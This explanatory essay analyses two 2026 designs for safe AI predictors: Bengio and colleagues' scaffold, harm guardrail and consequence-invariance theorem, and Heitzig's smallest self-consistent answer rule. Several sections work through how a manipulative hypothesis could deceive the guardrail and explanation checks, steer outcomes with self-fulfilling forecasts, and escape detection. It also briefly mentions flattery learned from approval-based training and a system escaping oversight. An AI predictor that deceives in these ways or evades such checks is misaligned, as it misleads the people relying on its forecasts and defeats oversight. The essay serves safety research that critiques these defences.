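The railway company can ask what would follow each possible announcement, but somebody still has to choose which one to make. Two designs from 2026 try to keep that choice away from the predictor. Bengio and colleagues give the choice to a scaffold that follows written rules. Heitzig has the oracle report a set of probabilities, which a mathematical rule fixes in advance.

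### The scaffold's choice

In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor answers questions such as "How likely is the founder to succeed if the scaffold releases the answer 40%?" The scaffold then decides which number, if any, to tell her. The predictor treats each release as an intervention, so supposing that the scaffold releases 40% can change its forecast of the founder's future but not its estimates about her past.

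The training data contain no effects of the predictor's own answers, so Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis one weight and each question one probability. Multiple self-consistent answers become a problem only when the scaffold has to pick one to release.

A released probability q should satisfy what Bengio and colleagues call the performative prediction consistency constraint:

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

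Here Q is the predictor's probability, y is the event, and x is the information supplied with the question. A number that satisfies the constraint is a fixed point of the predictor's estimates.

The answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all satisfy the constraint for the founder. The scaffold has to choose among them using explicit, auditable criteria, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. If the designers count a failed company as harm, the scaffold releases 0.9. The founder's prospects still depend on a choice, but people make that choice in advance and can explain it.

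Sometimes no answer satisfies the constraint. Suppose the coast road has a 70% chance of jamming after any forecast of 50% or less. If the forecast is higher, the police close the road to lorries and the chance drops to 10%. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release the answer that comes closest to satisfying the constraint. Here that is 50%, which is 20 percentage points too low.

A manipulative hypothesis can interfere before the scaffold chooses. In the earlier example, a 1% weight on the pessimistic hypothesis is enough to leave 0.1 as the only exact solution, so the scaffold has no other options to which it can apply its criteria. A small tolerance would help. The predictor's estimate after a release of 0.9 is 0.892, so a scaffold that accepted mismatches of up to 0.01 would keep 0.9 as an option. The written rules could include such a tolerance, because Bengio and colleagues accept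 the size of the mismatch as a criterion.

### Training that ignores what the answers cause

LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training a model to please people amounts to training it to care about the effects of its outputs, which leads to flattery and unintended goals.

Bengio and colleagues therefore keep those effects out of training, including when developers choose between saved versions of the predictor. If people later record what happened, developers can use the records as ordinary observations in a new training run.

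Self-fulfilling evidence can still build up from one run to the next. If the scaffold keeps showing founders a 10% chance of success, the resulting failures enter the next dataset, where they support the pessimistic hypothesis.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement, which they call consequence-invariance. Imagine relabelling possible futures, for instance by turning every future coin toss from heads to tails and the reverse. Suppose that the relabelling, σ, leaves the past alone and that the prior gives the new futures the same probability as the old ones. A predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling the question never changes its answer:

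Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

Training is consequence-invariant if it treats any predictor and its relabelled twin alike.

They illustrate this with a marker that starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor could therefore steer the marker towards +10 using only correct forecasts, by announcing 75% whenever the marker was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

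Consequence-invariance rules out steering towards +10. If the predictor announces a 75% chance of a step to the right at −5, it must announce a 75% chance of a step to the left at +5, but steering towards +10 would need a push to the right at both places. Consequence-invariance still allows steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse this. A founder's success and failure aren't mirror images as left and right are, so the requirement may rule out very little in her case. The requirement is also hard to verify from a predictor's answers.

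The requirement applies to training, but the finished predictor may still make lopsided errors. A reader of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues argued that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that mismatches between its model and the world could produce the equivalent of lasting goals without any hidden aim.

The exact posterior is always consequence-invariant. The proof relies only on relabelling leaving the prior and the past unchanged, so it also applies to a posterior that contains a manipulative hypothesis.

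### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it consults a guardrail, which is a predictor that estimates harm. The designers first describe a harmful event, H. The guardrail then compares the log odds of H with and without the release:

added risk = logit Q(H | do(release q)) − logit Q(H | do(release nothing))

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and a negative result counts as zero. If the added risk reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

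Suppose the finance ministry's bank has a 5% chance of a run if the scaffold releases nothing. Releasing a forecast of 98% would make a run 98% likely. That adds about 6.8 to the risk, measured in log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would block the forecast. Releasing a forecast of 5% would add no risk, so the guardrail would let the ministry see that self-consistent answer.

Small risks can add up over many answers, so designers who accept a total added risk of 1 and plan to release 100 answers might allow each answer 0.01. Bengio and colleagues suggest such budgets but haven't shown how the risks of separate answers combine.

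They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option. But if the general keeps her troops at home whenever she has no forecast, withholding a forecast about the river does the same damage as giving a false one.

### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Training only gradually brings a predictor close to the posterior, so it might produce something dangerous along the way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with its guardrail would raise the log odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never releasing anything. Their theorem bounds the chance of this at every stage of training:

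P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is defined by sorting randomly initialised predictors into bands by loss, which measures how much a predictor disagrees with the posterior. R_shell is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the share within a band. For example, if no band has more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training raises the share by at most a factor of 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

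The proof is short because it only adds up the bands. Showing that the two numbers are small is harder, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because nothing in the training signal points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. A predictor acts as its guardrail, and it would have to wrongly approve about 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

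0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They suggest testing the claim by searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim, but it could still be false if the search found none.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced this work, presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, because a dishonest predictor would have to make errors that training penalizes. This argument is a good reason to expect safety when the errors move the predictor away from the posterior, but it gives no protection against a false answer that the posterior already contains.

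### When the posterior contains the lie

Suppose the general's predictor matches the posterior exactly, so its loss is zero, and a manipulative hypothesis has half the weight when she asks about the river. The predictor then forecasts a 50% chance of a hard freeze instead of 90%. She sends troops only if the forecast is above 50%, though without any forecast she would send them to be safe. The designers have set the guardrail to prevent the enemy from capturing the capital.

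The agents in the manipulative hypothesis can also lie about this harm. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| What the scaffold does | Chance that the capital falls, honest hypothesis | Same, manipulative hypothesis | Average that the guardrail uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the forecast of 50% | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 |
| Releases nothing | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

By the guardrail's averages, releasing the forecast makes the capital slightly safer, so the scaffold releases it. The troops then stay at home, which actually raises the danger from 5% to 90%. The claim that withholding the forecast would be disastrous is false, but nobody finds out because the scaffold doesn't withhold it.

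The guardrail does make the agents' task harder. If they had given a 1% chance of defeat in both cases, the average without a forecast would have been 3%, and the guardrail would have blocked the release. They must therefore also overstate the chance of defeat without a forecast. But with these numbers, that takes only about 46% of the weight, less than the half they already need to change the forecast.

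This predictor does not count as dangerous under the safety theorem, because the theorem measures added risk by the posterior's own estimates, which are zero here. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Even their simpler fallback argument, which considers only what happens after unlimited training, depends on the assumption that the posterior's guarded answers are safe.

They also assume a neutral prior, meaning one that is broad and has no preference about outcomes. Their examples include a prior that favours short descriptions. They expect mechanisms that could support a difficult, harmful plan to occupy only a small part of the space of possible models. They may be right, but a small part of the space can hold a large share of the weight after the data have eliminated most of the rest. Christiano, Cohen and Wyeth were arguing about this share, and assuming neutrality doesn't settle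 their dispute.

### Looking for the hidden agent

Bengio and colleagues reply that if an explanation involving a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could find it by asking the predictor to explain the data. They add that the system should become more cautious, because a model that contains a malicious agent will predict the harm that the agent does.

The reply works for an ordinary wrongdoer. If the data suggest that a saboteur has been loosening bolts on a dam, the hypothesis that describes him also predicts that the dam may fail, which raises the guardrail's estimate of harm. But the agents in a manipulative hypothesis control what it predicts, so they can make it predict that the dam is sound.

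Asking for an explanation has a similar weakness. An explainer proposes statements that might account for the data, and the predictor gives each one a probability. Suppose the explainer proposes "someone is manipulating the forecasts". The honest hypotheses give this a low probability because they contain no manipulators. The manipulative hypothesis also gives it a low probability, because the agents decide what it predicts. The average is therefore low, which reassures the general.

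It would be better to ask for the posterior probability of one causal model. The framework treats each model as a statement that can be true or false, and the model's weight follows from Bayes' rule, so the agents can't hide that weight. But people would first have to pick out the right model from an enormous number and then recognise what it does. If Xu is right that such a program need contain only the physics of another universe, its text wouldn't mention manipulation.

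The design also requires that any causal mechanism the predictor uses for future events was at work in the past, where data can test it. This excludes a crude hypothesis whose rules change in January, but it still allows a sudden change of behaviour in a simulated universe whose laws stay the same throughout, because the inhabitants can decide in January to lie.

### One answer is enough

Bengio and colleagues rely most on the argument that sustained harm requires many coordinated errors. They apply it whether the errors come from an inner optimiser, a poor approximation, or a posterior that attributes the data to a hidden strategic actor. The argument is most convincing for slow harms like the chatbot's. A system that tried to escape human oversight would probably also need many mutually consistent false safety judgements.

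In the river example, a single false forecast is enough to keep the troops at home. A single answer is also enough to persuade a government to surrender. The result of the chatbot calculation is tiny because it multiplies 1% by itself 10,000 times. With only one error, the result would be 1%.

Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. LawZero likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes. A lie from a manipulative hypothesis would count as such a mistake, because the predictor is only reporting its posterior. The safety case therefore provides the least coverage for the pivotal decisions that would most attract manipulative agents.

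A single error also has little effect on the training loss, even when the predictor's answer departs from the posterior. Suppose training measures loss in bits and draws the river question once in a billion times. A predictor that answers 0.1 where the posterior gives 0.9 would add about 2.5 billionths of a bit to its average loss. The design requires a minimum share of training to go to questions about harm as a group, but it doesn't guarantee a share for each question.

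Even when harm requires thousands of false answers, one hypothesis could supply them all, so nobody would have to arrange them separately. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare is about how a predictor can differ from the posterior. If the posterior already contains the false answers, a predictor can give them without differing from it.

These answers also bring the hypothesis no penalty during the predictor's lifetime, because the training data are fixed. The general can partly restore the penalty by asking every week, as before, and including last week's freeze in the question, which has the same effect as updating the weights.

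### The smallest answer that holds together

Even if the criteria are audited, whoever writes them still has a choice to make. Heitzig proposes a rule that depends only on which answers are self-consistent, not on which outcomes are good or easy to predict. He accepts that the oracle will influence people, since they consult it to act on its answers, but worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom to choose between self-fulfilling answers.

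Requiring only that the true probability lie in the reported set once people have heard it doesn't determine which set to report. For the founder, {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this condition. They have nothing in common, so there is no single smallest acceptable set, and picking one would again mean choosing among outcomes. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets the condition, but it gives her no information.

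Heitzig therefore asks for more. A founder who hears "10% to 30%" may settle on 20% and act as if that had been the answer. The probability that results should then also lie in the set. And every probability in the set should be the result of some narrowing of this kind, so that the oracle doesn't include possibilities for no reason. If f(C) is the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C, the condition is

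C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The right-hand side, F(C), collects the results of every smaller set that a reader might adopt, including the empty set, which stands for no answer. A larger C has more subsets, so F(C) never shrinks when C grows. This makes F a monotone operator.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a monotone operator of this kind has a smallest fixed point. Let L be the intersection of all sets C for which F(C) lies inside C, including the full range from 0 to 1. Because F is monotone and L lies inside each C, F(L) lies inside each F(C) and therefore inside each C. So F(L) lies inside L. Applying F again shows that F(L) is also one of these sets, so L lies inside F(L) and the two are equal. L is the smallest fixed point because every fixed point is one of these sets and therefore contains L.

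Unlike the theorem that guarantees a correct public forecast, this one doesn't require reactions to the forecast to be continuous, and it gives only one answer, so the oracle doesn't have to choose among outcomes.

### What the founder would hear

To work out the founder's answer, Heitzig has to say how she reacts to a range. He supposes that she responds to its midpoint, m, but that a wide range unsettles her and pulls her chance towards 0.4, which is what it would have been without an answer. If r is the width of the range,

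f(C) = (1 − 0.6r) × g(m) + 0.6r × 0.4

where g is the reaction function for single numbers from the earlier example.

The calculation starts with no answer announced, which gives 0.40. Announcing only 0.40 would give 0.31, so the set becomes 0.40 and 0.31. This set has two new subsets. Announcing only 0.31 would give 0.23, and announcing both numbers would give 0.27. The next round takes all the subsets of these four numbers, and so on.

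The numbers drift down towards the pessimistic fixed point. The smallest self-consistent answer is a set containing everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus sparse, separate values up to 0.40. It doesn't include 0.8 or 0.9, because a process that starts at 0.40 never gets past the unstable fixed point at 0.8.

Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, which finds the smallest self-consistent set containing the no-answer baseline and every individual number that would be correct if announced. For the founder, this set is the full range from 0.10 to 0.90.

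His formula also gives the founder's chances after each answer, which shows how much the choice of rule matters to her.

| What the oracle announces | Chance of success that then holds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| The smallest answer (0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered values up to 0.40) | 0.22 |
| The even-handed answer (0.10 to 0.90) | 0.41 |

The smallest answer is correct, and nobody chose it to hurt the founder, but it nearly halves her chances of success. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision. Whoever makes that choice for founders in general affects how many succeed. The improvement is that people make the choice once, openly, before they know which companies it will help.

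### From the baseline to the equilibrium

An answer with a scattered tail is awkward to read and calculate. The result is often much simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. Heitzig proves that the smallest self-consistent interval runs from the no-answer baseline to the fixed point reached by starting at that baseline and repeatedly correcting the forecast. The theorem requires that a higher forecast never lowers the probability, that small changes in the forecast have small effects, and that the reaction to a range always lies among the reactions to the single numbers in it.

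The founder's case doesn't meet the last condition, because a range unsettles her, but a direct calculation still gives the interval from 0.10 to 0.40. She can read this as meaning that her chance would have been 40% if she hadn't asked, and would fall to 10% if everyone kept adjusting to the latest forecast.

In practice the oracle can round the ends of the interval outwards, say to the nearest percentage point. This leaves a finite number of possible intervals, so the calculation must end, and the rounded interval is never narrower than the exact one.

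The interval depends heavily on the baseline, which is the founder's chance without an answer. Suppose the conditions of the theorem hold. If the baseline is 81%, the oracle reports 81% to 90%. If it is 79%, the oracle reports 10% to 79%, because the unstable fixed point at 80% lies between the two baselines. The founder's situation is almost the same in both cases, but she would probably make quite different plans based on the two reports.

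The even-handed answer avoids this jump by being very wide. A range from 10% to 90% is an honest description of what could happen, but it doesn't help the founder decide by Friday whether to leave her job. Narrowing the answer is also a problem, because the condition covers only cases where everyone adopts the same part of the range. If the founder takes the high end seriously and her investors take the low end seriously, no single part of the range describes what they do.

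Heitzig presents his rule as a possible criterion for the scaffold in the other design. They don't fit perfectly, because that scaffold releases one probability and his rule produces a set. He also suggests that the guardrail could use a set of harm estimates and base its decision on the highest. In the general's case, if the set included the honest hypothesis's estimate of a 90% chance of defeat, the guardrail would block the forecast even with most of the weight on the manipulative hypothesis. The designers would then have to decide how unlikely a hypothesis can be before they exclude it.

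### Reactions that nobody observes

When an answer has no effect on the event, Heitzig's set contains only one number, the predictor's ordinary forecast. For the river, this is the same average that the general received before, which still includes the manipulative hypothesis's 0.1. The rule selects among answers that the predictor considers correct, and it provides no way to check whether they are.

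When the answer affects the outcome, the problem of untested answers recurs on a larger scale. With whole percentages as endpoints, the rule needs an estimate of f for each of 5,151 possible intervals, but the outcome tests only the estimate for the announced interval. Heitzig proposes training the network that makes these estimates on accuracy alone and blocking any training signal from passing back through the search for the smallest answer. This removes the network's reward for steering but provides no evidence about the unannounced intervals.

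A manipulative hypothesis could use that freedom, for example by misstating the baseline. This is possible because an oracle that always answers never observes what happens when it stays silent. Suppose the founder's true baseline is 81%, and a hypothesis with 2% of the weight falsely gives it as zero. The weighted average baseline falls to about 79%, and the reported interval changes from 81–90% to 10–79%.

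The even-handed rule is no safer. It starts from the list of single numbers that the predictor considers self-consistent, and a pessimistic hypothesis with 1% of the weight removes every number except 0.1 from that list. The even-handed answer, which used to reach 90%, then contains nothing above 40%. By Heitzig's formula, the founder's real chance of success drops from 41% to about 22%.
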